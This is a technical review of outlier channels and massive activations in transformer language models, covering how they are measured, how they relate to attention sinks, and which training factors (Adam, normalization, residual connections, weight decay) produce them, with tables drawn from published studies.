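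## The far tail in transformers: outlier channels and massive activations

Most of the far tail in a transformer comes from outlier channels and massive activations. An outlier channel has large values on most tokens. A massive activation is a single value in one channel at one token, often the first token of the text, and can be thousands of times larger than a typical value. Outlier channels produce far more of the values beyond 6σ, but massive activations lie much further from the mean.

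### Outlier channels

The usual definition comes from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*. A channel counts as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because 8-bit storage no longer harmed the model's predictions once all channels reaching that magnitude were kept in 16 bits. They set the other two thresholds so that only one channel qualified in their smallest model, which has 125 million weights.

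In a model with 6.7 billion weights, LLM.int8() reports about 150,000 outlier values per text of 2,048 tokens, summed over all layers but confined to six channels. In nearly every outlier channel, the large values were either all positive or all negative. They were up to 20 times as large as the values in other channels.

Six channels that are large on 75% of tokens, as in these counts, would account for 0.11% of all values in a model of width 4,096. If those values are at least ten times the σ of the other channels, they all lie beyond 6σ, even when σ is computed over all channels, including these six. Values beyond 6σ are then about half a million times as common as in a Gaussian.

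Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models with up to 13 billion weights. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, outliers spread from 65% to 100% of layers and from 35% to 75% of token positions. The increase was gradual when they ordered the models by perplexity instead of size, so the number of weights is probably not the only cause.

Outlier channels also occur in newer models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSC*, divided the channels of Qwen3-8B into small groups and flagged values above five times the layer's mean absolute value, which would be 4σ for a Gaussian. Within each group, the largest flagged value fell in the same channel on 60–80% of the affected tokens at the inputs to attention layers, but on only 20–35% at the inputs to the second matrix of the MLP layers. Chance would give about 3% in a group of 32 channels. The extreme values inside MLP layers therefore move between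 channels much more than those at the attention inputs, though still not at random.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The hidden state here includes the activations of all tokens and channels at one depth of the residual stream.

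Such values are extremely rare. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in a short text, and no more in a longer text. All four are in channels 1415 and 2533, two on the first token and two on the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both on the first token.

Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier channels in these models, counting only channels that met the definition in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. Channel 1415 therefore has mostly unremarkable values outside its few special tokens.

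The distinction can be less clear in other models. Kaul and colleagues found that certain channels in GPT2-Medium are large at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token. A model can also have an outlier channel without massive activations, as Sun and colleagues found in one vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. One of its channels was uniformly large on every patch.

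### The largest value in standard deviations

Sun and colleagues list the five largest magnitudes in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B as 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The tenth largest is 45.7 and the hundredth is 10.6. One percent of the magnitudes exceed 1.1, 10% exceed 0.6, and the median is 0.2.

These figures give a σ of about 16 if the hidden state has about 40,000 values, as it does for their example text. The squares of the five largest values add up to about 10.2 million, and the rest add little, so σ is roughly the square root of 10.2 million divided by 40,000. The robust estimate, the median magnitude divided by 0.6745, is only about 0.3.

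| | Gaussian, 40,000 values | LLaMA2-7B, ordinary σ of 16 | LLaMA2-7B, robust σ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values beyond 2σ | 1,820 | 10 to 99 | about 4,000 |
| Values beyond 3σ | 108 | 5 to 9 | 400 to 4,000 |
| Values beyond 6σ | 0.00008 | 5 to 9 | 100 to 400 |
| Position of the largest | 4.3σ | 164σ | about 9,000σ |

The ranges are based on the few magnitudes that Sun and colleagues published, and the robust figures are approximate because the median is reported to only one significant digit.

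With the ordinary σ, this hidden state has at most 1/18 as many values beyond 2σ as a Gaussian, and at most 1/12 as many beyond 3σ. Its largest value is at 164σ, compared with 4.3σ for a Gaussian sample of the same size. The counts are low because the extreme values inflate σ, which masks other large values. With the robust σ, about 10% of the values lie beyond 2σ, more than twice the Gaussian rate, so the values outside the extreme tail are not Gaussian either.

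How many σ a massive activation lies from the mean also depends on the length of the text. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 17 million values at each depth, but still only four massive activations. Their squares are averaged over 400 times as many values, so the ordinary σ falls to around 1, and the same activation of 2,622 would lie a few thousand σ from the mean.

### A magnitude of 6 or six standard deviations

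The original definition of an outlier channel uses a magnitude threshold of 6.0, not a multiple of σ. Later papers differ in how they describe it. For example, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "6σ rule".

The confusion may come from separate work on BERT. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort counted values as outliers if they were more than six standard deviations from the mean of the whole activation tensor. Their 2023 paper uses the same rule.

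The two thresholds coincide only if the mean is 0 and σ is 1. Layer normalization gives each token's vector this mean and σ, so the thresholds may roughly agree just after it, although the learned scale that follows can change σ. The thresholds differ greatly in the residual stream. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a magnitude of 6 is 0.4σ by the ordinary estimate of σ and about 20σ by the robust one.

A fixed magnitude threshold also does not transfer well between models. For Gemma-2-27B, the token with the largest activation that Chen and colleagues list has a median magnitude of 122, so a threshold of 6 would flag nearly every channel in that token.

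### Maxima in recent models

Chen and colleagues measured the largest activation in 27 versions of open models from eight families. They ran each model on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded values in the residual stream and at several points inside the layers. For four models, they repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts. The maximum varied by at most about 10%, so it does not depend on a few unusual texts.

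The maxima ranged from about 120 to nearly 700,000. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest value was in the residual stream. The other three models, which were not in that comparison, were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Instruction tuning left the maximum almost unchanged in two of them and reduced it from 30,848 to 22,144 in the largest model.

For each listed maximum, the paper gives the median magnitude in the same token, but no standard deviations. The last column below uses this median to estimate a robust σ for that token.

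| Model | Largest activation | Median magnitude in its token | Ratio | Distance in robust σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | 15,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | 3,800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 | 1,800 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | 390 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | 190 |
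| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | 120 |

At each depth, 19.5 million tokens of width 4,096 contain about 80 billion values. If these were Gaussian, the largest would be near 6.9σ. Even the lowest value in the last column is about 18 times that.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Chen and colleagues report that the largest activations in two such models were 14 and 23 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar size. They compared only these two pairs, and the models in each pair may also have been trained differently. The other activations in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B are smaller too, so its maximum is almost as many robust σ from zero as that of the ordinary model Qwen3-32B.

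Newer models do not consistently have longer or shorter tails than older ones. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B, the maximum falls by a factor of 18 and its ratio to the median by a factor of 20. In Gemma, the maximum of the 27B model rises from 157,696 in Gemma 2 to 696,320 in Gemma 3, although only the Gemma 3 version is instruction-tuned.

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 main models as having massive activations. They compare each value with the median of the values in its own token, whereas Sun and colleagues use the median of the whole table. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails Chen and colleagues' test because the other values in its extreme token are also large. The other three models that fail are Qwen3.5 models.

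The printed values support only 18 of the 20 passes. The exceptions are Gemma-2-2B, whose listed maximum of 2,992 is only 59 times the median of 50.5, and Qwen3.5-27B, where the ratio is 742. Both could still pass on a different token, since one qualifying value anywhere in the residual stream is enough.

### Kurtosis by layer in BERT

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* measures how the tail changes with depth in BERT-base. The table gives the kurtosis and the share of energy (the sum of squares) in the top 1% of channels, which is about eight of the 768.

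| Position | Kurtosis | Share of energy in the top 1% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (the starting vectors) | 9 | 15% |
| Layer 1 | 14 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 41 | 29% |
| Layer 4 | 73 | 37% |
| Layer 10 | 135 | 49% |
| Layer 11 | 271 | 55% |
| Pooler (final stage) | 73 | 53% |

The kurtosis is three times the Gaussian value at the embeddings, and by layer 11 about eight channels hold more than half of the energy. If a single channel held all of that 55%, with the same magnitude on every token, the kurtosis would be about 768 × 0.55², or 232. The measured value is higher, so if it was computed over all values pooled together, the dominant channels must be larger on some tokens than on others. That agrees with Bondarenko and colleagues' finding that BERT's outliers occur mainly on separators and punctuation.

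These figures come from 64 validation examples, one task and one training run, so the exact values could change considerably with more data. Bondarenko and colleagues report an average kurtosis of 3,076 for two BERT-base models they trained themselves. Since the kurtosis of a single token's vector cannot exceed 768, they must have pooled values from many tokens.

### Where massive activations appear and disappear

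In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Chen and colleagues found similar jumps followed by plateaus in Qwen2.5, but a more gradual increase with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, traced the jump in LLaMA2-7B to the MLP in layer 2. A few neurons there respond extremely strongly to particular tokens, and unusually large output weights send the result to channels 1415 and 2533. The residual stream then carries these values forward. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single channel in the input to such an MLP controls the jump, and that massive activations appear once that channel's value passes a threshold.

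The last layers remove massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports a value of −1,211 in channel 4743 of the first token in LLaMA2-13B. The last two layers add 415 and 824 at the same position, which nearly cancels it.

Massive activations usually occur on tokens that carry little meaning. Besides the first token, Sun and colleagues found them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of" in several models. They suggest that a model can overwrite the vectors of these tokens without losing much information. The first token is also a convenient place for massive activations because every later token can attend to it.

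### Removing or replacing extreme values

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations matter by changing them at the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the model as usual. In one version they set these activations to zero, and in another they replaced each with its average over 100 texts.

| Model and change | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
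|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to own average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to own average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, while zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive activations, but not on their small variations from text to text.

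The largest activation in LLaMA2-13B varies little across texts, averaging −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6. It is an extreme outlier compared with the other values in the same text, but ordinary compared with the values at the same position in other texts. In the far tail of an image network, by contrast, extreme values depend on what the image contains.

Raman and colleagues repeated the test in five models and found that the results depended on where they intervened. Zeroing massive activations in the MLP's output raised the perplexity of LLaMA3.1-8B from 6.9 to about 21,600. Zeroing them one step earlier, before the MLP's final matrix, raised it only to 7.1. They report that the earlier change also stops massive activations from appearing later, and conclude from this that most of them are unnecessary.

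That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the harm from removing the output values directly. Perhaps the earlier change leaves enough of the signal to produce a smaller but still useful output. Raman and colleagues also tried replacing massive activations with a mean, which was as harmful as zeroing them in the MLP's output. They used the mean of the whole table, which is typically close to zero, instead of each activation's own average, so this does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result.

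GPT-2 was an exception. Zeroing the massive activations in its MLP output raised perplexity only from 14.8 to 14.9, so models don't always need their extreme activations to perform well.

Some outlier channels matter just as much. When Dettmers and colleagues set at most seven of them to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for seven random channels. The most-attended token's share of attention also fell from about 40% to 20%. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) trained several small BERT models and removed one channel at a time. In one model, removing one outlier channel cut accuracy on a language test from 79.2% to 47.4%. In another, removing one outlier channel lowered accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, while removing a different one lowered it by only 0.8.

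### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of attention even though it carries little information. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero even when no other token is relevant.

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens. An and colleagues found a 95% overlap in LLaMA2-7B. In the same model, Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 onward, immediately after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Most attention scores in these layers are negative, but the scores for these tokens are slightly positive, so they receive most of the attention weight.

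Normalization helps explain how a massive activation can produce the same effect in every text. Suppose a token of width 4,096 has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two channels and values of around 0.3 elsewhere. The root mean square of the vector is about 48. Dividing by it gives 55 and 33 in the two large channels and only about 0.006 in the others. The normalized vector is therefore almost the same whatever the text contains, and so are the key and the value that the attention layer computes from it. (The value is the vector that the attention layer averages.)

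The output of the attention layer is a weighted sum of these value vectors. Sun and colleagues split this sum into the contributions from the sink tokens and from all the other tokens. The sink tokens' contribution was nearly identical for every token that attended to them. They conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases for attention.

They tested this by training a small GPT-2 with an additional learned key and value in each attention head. The model performed as well as the standard one but developed no massive activations. Some vision transformers already have similar additions, extra learned tokens called registers. In the largest one that Sun and colleagues examined, the massive activations were all on one register. Replacing every register's activations with their averages left the model's accuracy at 87.0%.

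An and colleagues offer a different interpretation, based on the fact that sink tokens tend to have small value vectors. If a token gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value is close to zero, the contribution of all other tokens shrinks to a tenth. The sink's activations are fixed, but each attention head can adjust the sink's weight for each token, and so control how much the other tokens contribute.

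To separate the two interpretations, An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2.

| Attention layer | Did extreme activations form? |
|---|---|
| Standard | Yes |
| Fixed bias added to the output | Yes |
| Bias that depends on the input, added separately | Yes |
| Extra learned key and value that compete for attention | No |
| Output multiplied by a learned factor that depends on the input | No |

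A bias alone did not prevent the extreme values, but both changes that let the model shrink the output did. Sun and colleagues also added an extra key and value, so their result fits this interpretation too. The evidence favours scaling over a fixed bias, though it comes from a small model that An and colleagues trained on about two billion tokens.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This timing is compatible with massive activations helping to create sinks, but the measurements used only eight texts.

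However, sinks do not always require massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how gradients flow during training suppressed massive activations but not sinks. The link is also looser in models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens in these models rank lower by magnitude than in standard transformers, and that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next.

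Kaul and colleagues point out that an attention sink on the first token could explain the extreme values there, but not outlier channels, which are large at every position. They conclude that attention sinks and outlier channels have separate causes and need separate remedies.

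## What produces the far tail during training

Extreme activations develop during training. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) ran real text through the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with random initial weights, and the activations stayed below 10. In the trained model, most layers had activations above 1,000. Researchers have attributed these extreme values to the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), the attention layers, the MLP weights and the residual connections.

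### Why Adam favours individual channels

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error depends on that weight. Most transformer developers use Adam instead. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Because of the division by √v, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

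This makes Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have constant gradients of 0.1 and 10. Adam moves each by about η per step. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but in the original coordinates this step changes the second weight by 1.4η and leaves the first unchanged. Plain gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

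The architecture gives almost no reason for a channel to behave differently from any other direction in the residual stream. Layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, so if we rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match, the model's outputs stay the same. When channels do behave differently, researchers say the model has a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues found one in a model with 200 million weights, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer reached magnitudes above 6.

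Layer normalization was one possible cause, because it subtracts the mean over channels and scales each channel separately. Elhage and colleagues removed both operations, and the model learned equally well but had tails at least as heavy. They also considered rounding error, which could make it useful to keep large and small values in different channels. To test this, they rotated the trained model's weights, and the model's error changed far less than it does between training runs with different random starts.

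Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models also learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The heavy tail reappeared in the layers' rotated coordinates when all layers shared one rotation, but only small tails remained when every connection to the stream had its own. Extreme values therefore develop along the axes of the layers' weights, mainly when many layers share those axes. This made Adam the most likely cause, though the team did not try another optimizer.

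A later experiment trained a transformer with 12 million weights on simple children's stories. When trained with Adam, the model's activations had an excess kurtosis above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, which averages past gradients but does not rescale each weight's update separately, it stayed near 0. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the difference does not come from one model having learned less.

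Kaul and colleagues found the same pattern in a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. RMSProp divides by √v but does not average the gradient itself. The model trained with gradient descent was also the worst at predicting text, so this comparison would be less convincing without the smaller experiment.

### Optimizers without a preference for channels

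Gradient descent is too slow to be a practical replacement for Adam. Kaul and colleagues instead propose OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices so that Adam's averages no longer follow the channel axes. OrthoAdam and a change to attention together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. Large values could still exist along other directions, as they can after a rotation.

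SOAP, another optimizer, applies Adam's rule after a rotation that it computes from the gradients during training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, the published version of He, Noci and colleagues' 2024 paper, compares SOAP with AdamW in OPT models with 125 million weights. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The table gives results for a standard transformer, one with Bondarenko and colleagues' gated attention, and one with an "Outlier Protected" design that omits the usual normalization. The kurtosis here compares channel sizes and has a minimum of 1.

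| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis of channel sizes | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

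SOAP lowered both kurtosis and perplexity in every architecture. But raising Adam's ε in the standard transformer reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 while increasing 8-bit perplexity from 59 to 216. That figure varied widely with the text used to set the quantization range.

A larger ε weakens Adam's rescaling, mostly for weights with small gradients. In a standard model with 7 billion weights, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned considerably more slowly. A lower learning rate also reduced kurtosis, in some cases without slowing training.

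Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the step size along the principal directions of the gradient matrix, whereas Adam adjusts it for each weight (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). If we rotate the gradient matrix, Muon's step rotates with it, so the rule doesn't inherently favor channels over other directions. Developers have used versions of Muon to pretrain large models, including Kimi K2 and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. They typically use AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer, so channels could still acquire a special role there.

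Limited evidence suggests that such optimizers can prevent outliers at scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work by Park and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using an optimizer chosen to avoid a privileged basis. The model did not develop the usual outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other. Fine-tuning is a weak test, because the original training may already have produced outlier channels.

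### Normalization and similar tokens

The Outlier Protected design has lower kurtosis than the standard one with the same optimizer, so Adam's bias toward channels does not explain the difference. It removes the normalization before each layer, shrinks what each layer adds to the residual stream, and normalizes only the queries and keys. At 7 billion weights, its peak kurtosis stayed under 10 and it learned as well as the standard design, though He and colleagues trained both on only 6 billion tokens.

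They connect kurtosis with how similar different tokens' vectors are. If all the vectors have the same length, their result can be written as

kurtosis of channel sizes + channel correlation = width × average squared cosine similarity.

The cosine similarity of two tokens is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The channel correlation term is never negative, and it grows when different channels tend to be large on the same tokens.

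At width 4,096, an average squared similarity of 0.64 makes the right-hand side about 2,600. The kurtosis can then be very high, or as low as 1 if the correlation term accounts for the rest. Rotating the vectors changes how the total divides between the two terms, but not the total. Similar tokens therefore make a high kurtosis possible, and an optimizer that favours channels makes it more likely.

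In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. He et al. found that this link between kurtosis and token similarity depends on whether the optimizer rescales weights one by one. They conclude that normalization layers combined with such an optimizer produce the most extreme outlier channels.

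### Attention heads with nothing to do

Attention layers turn scores into weights with the softmax function. For scores s₁, s₂, …, the weight on token i is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so to add almost nothing to the output, it must put most of its weight on a sink token with a small value vector. If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores, the sink's score must be about 11.5 higher than theirs to get 99% of the weight. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that training produces very large activations in earlier layers to create such gaps.

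Kaul and colleagues tested a version of softmax called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. If four tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 25% of the attention, while softmax-1 gives each 0.7%. In otherwise identical GPT-2 models, softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The outlier channels remained, which is strong evidence that they don't depend on attention sinks.

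Language models usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When Kaul and colleagues lifted this restriction for the first ten tokens, the fifth token became the attention sink instead of the first.

Other changes to softmax have had mixed results. Bondarenko and colleagues' version raised kurtosis in OPT, while Softpick lowered it sharply. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) modified Bondarenko and colleagues' method to work also for language models that predict each token from the preceding ones.

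Larger experiments suggest that attention sinks and extreme activations can change independently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then retrained it with one change at a time. The table's sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
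|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Learned but fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A tanh-like function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
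| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a learned factor. When that factor depended on the token's current vector, most attention sinks disappeared and the largest activation fell 20-fold, in line with An and colleagues' experiments on a much smaller model. When the factor was the same for every token, the largest activation only halved. Doubling the training text also halved it, so a halving is weak evidence about the cause.

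The two normalization changes greatly reduced the largest activation but left the sinks in place. Training without short contexts made sinks much rarer but raised the largest activation tenfold, so having fewer sinks does not guarantee smaller activations. The study reports only the largest value, so it cannot show how these changes affect outlier channels or how often activations exceed 3σ.

### Aligned weights in MLP layers

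Attention may make a massive activation useful, but an MLP layer usually computes it. Liang and colleagues explain how ordinary inputs can produce such a large output. Leaving out the nonlinearity, an MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. The output in one channel is w·(Ax), where w is the row of B for that channel. Singular value decomposition splits A into a sum of simple parts, which gives

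output = s₁(w·u₁)(v₁·x) + s₂(w·u₂)(v₂·x) + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies this by a strength sᵢ, and writes the result along another direction uᵢ. The output becomes extreme when the input lines up with vᵢ and the channel's weights line up with uᵢ, because sᵢ and the two alignments multiply.

Liang and colleagues checked this on an activation of 880 in a vision transformer. The largest term had a strength of 18.2, a weight factor of −9.2 and an input factor of −5.6, and their product is 938. Including the nonlinearity changed the prediction to 884, within 0.5% of the observed value. The decomposition is exact for the linear part of the layer, so the interesting result is that a single term accounts for nearly the whole activation. The decomposition does not explain why training aligned the weights.

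In Llama's MLP layers, the effect can be stronger because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the two sums behave almost identically for the neurons behind massive activations, so the output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. The affected channels share nearly the same direction, which explains why they become large together and in almost fixed ratios.

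The first token reliably triggers this mechanism because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear transformation to it in every text and push it towards the triggering direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

Large activations also develop in models without MLP layers, though they are smaller. Replacing the MLP layers with single linear layers reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 688, and using only attention layers reduced it to 637. In these models, large values built up gradually over many layers instead of in one step.

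Liang and colleagues also fed random Gaussian numbers into the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, still found extreme activations, and concluded that the cause is independent of the data. The experiment shows that a trained model can produce extreme values without meaningful input. But the model learned its weights from real text, so the training data may still be part of the cause.

### Penalizing large activations

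Liang and colleagues' remedy, also called TWEO, adds a penalty to the training loss. After each block, it takes the average of

(|activation| / 3)⁴

over all tokens and channels, averages the results over blocks and multiplies by 0.01. An activation of 1.5 contributes 0.06 to the average before division by the number of values, an activation of 30 contributes 10,000, and one of 3,000 contributes a trillion. Apart from the scaling, this is the average fourth power, which is also the numerator of kurtosis when the mean is zero. Unlike kurtosis, the penalty also rises when all activations grow together.

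In a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion weights, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 32,889 to 19. Perplexity improved from 13.84 to 12.39 at 16 bits. The model also trained successfully with 8-bit floating-point numbers, whereas training without the penalty failed. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For one vision model, the peak with the penalty is 35.2 in the text but 22 in the table, though both are far below the original 6,402.

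These results show that a model can learn well without extreme activations. They are weaker evidence that weight alignment causes them, because the penalty would suppress large values whatever their cause. The paper also gives no kurtosis or exceedance rates. A maximum of 19 could be an ordinary Gaussian extreme if σ is 4, but a far outlier if σ is 0.5.

### What residual connections preserve

Ji and colleagues argue that residual connections preserve heavy tails that mixing would otherwise remove. If a channel's new value is a sum of 4,096 independent terms of similar size, its excess kurtosis is about 1/4,096 of the terms' average. If a residual connection instead adds the layer's output to the channel's old value, and that output is independent and Gaussian with a tenth of the channel's variance, the channel keeps 83% of its excess kurtosis.

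This calculation explains why heavy tails persist, but not where they come from. It also assumes that channels are independent, which is not true of real activations. Ji and colleagues present their analysis as an idealization, and they tested it by training 24-layer transformers with and without residual connections on about 13 billion tokens.

| Model | Average accuracy on eight tests | Activation tails |
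|---|---|---|
| Residual, AdamW | 44.9% | Heavy, with kurtosis rising throughout training |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 45.2% | Less heavy, but clearly non-Gaussian |
| Residual-free, KL Shampoo | 43.5% | Close to Gaussian |

KL Shampoo, like SOAP, takes account of relationships between weights instead of rescaling each one separately. With this optimizer, removing the residual connections lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The model without them had an excess kurtosis of 0.26 in layer 16. A Student-t distribution with that kurtosis has about 0.43% of its values beyond 3σ, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

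The residual-free model also needed weights initialized as scaled orthogonal matrices and a layer-dependent adjustment to its attention scores. Its near-Gaussian activations therefore result from the full training setup. Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that removing the residual connections would not be enough with an Adam-like optimizer, because its updates can quickly destroy the even mixing that orthogonal matrices provide. The residual-free model also trained more slowly, at 1.7 steps per second compared with 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW.

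A network can have residual connections without heavy tails. The Outlier Protected design has them, and its channels were almost equal in size when it was trained with SOAP. Elhage and colleagues' rotation experiments suggest one reason the connections matter. All layers share the residual stream's channels, so many layers can add to the same outlier. Without a residual stream, each layer writes its output in its own coordinates.

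### How large massive activations grow

A sink token receives attention from many later tokens, so during training it collects gradients from all of them. Normalization divides the gradient reaching a token's vector by that vector's root mean square. A large activation raises the root mean square, so it can protect the sink token from an excessive gradient. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested this by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, so the protection depends on the size of the whole vector rather than on one particular channel.

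The weights that write to a large channel keep growing only if the optimizer strengthens them faster than weight decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients would strengthen them at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far too slowly to offset a weight decay of 0.01. Adam's division by √v raises the rate above 0.01. Adam therefore helps sustain large channels as well as align them with the axes.

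In a model with 51 million weights, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√(weight decay), so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that removing weight decay in a model with 7 billion weights raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity.

Chance determines which channels become large. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest channels on the sink token. In the version that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracked closely, the three channels that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Adam's rescaling helped sustain both the channels that stayed large and those that later shrank, so it does not explain which ones stayed large.

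### Competing explanations or different extreme values

Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the final answer. His design, Ledger Residuals, gives the model two streams. Layers can overwrite the first but can only add to the second, and the output is computed from the second alone. If the conflict between the two roles caused the massive activations, the second stream should have none.

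The table shows results for models with 290 million weights and similar perplexity. The middle column gives the largest channel's average magnitude divided by the median channel's. The last column compares the leading channel's magnitude on the first token with its magnitude over all tokens.

| Model | Largest channel relative to median | First token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
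| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger Residuals, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger Residuals, answer stream with stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier still formed in the answer stream, and a penalty on how much the model wrote there concentrated it further on the first token. Vemula concludes that massive activations are functional and that models rebuild them wherever they read their answer from.

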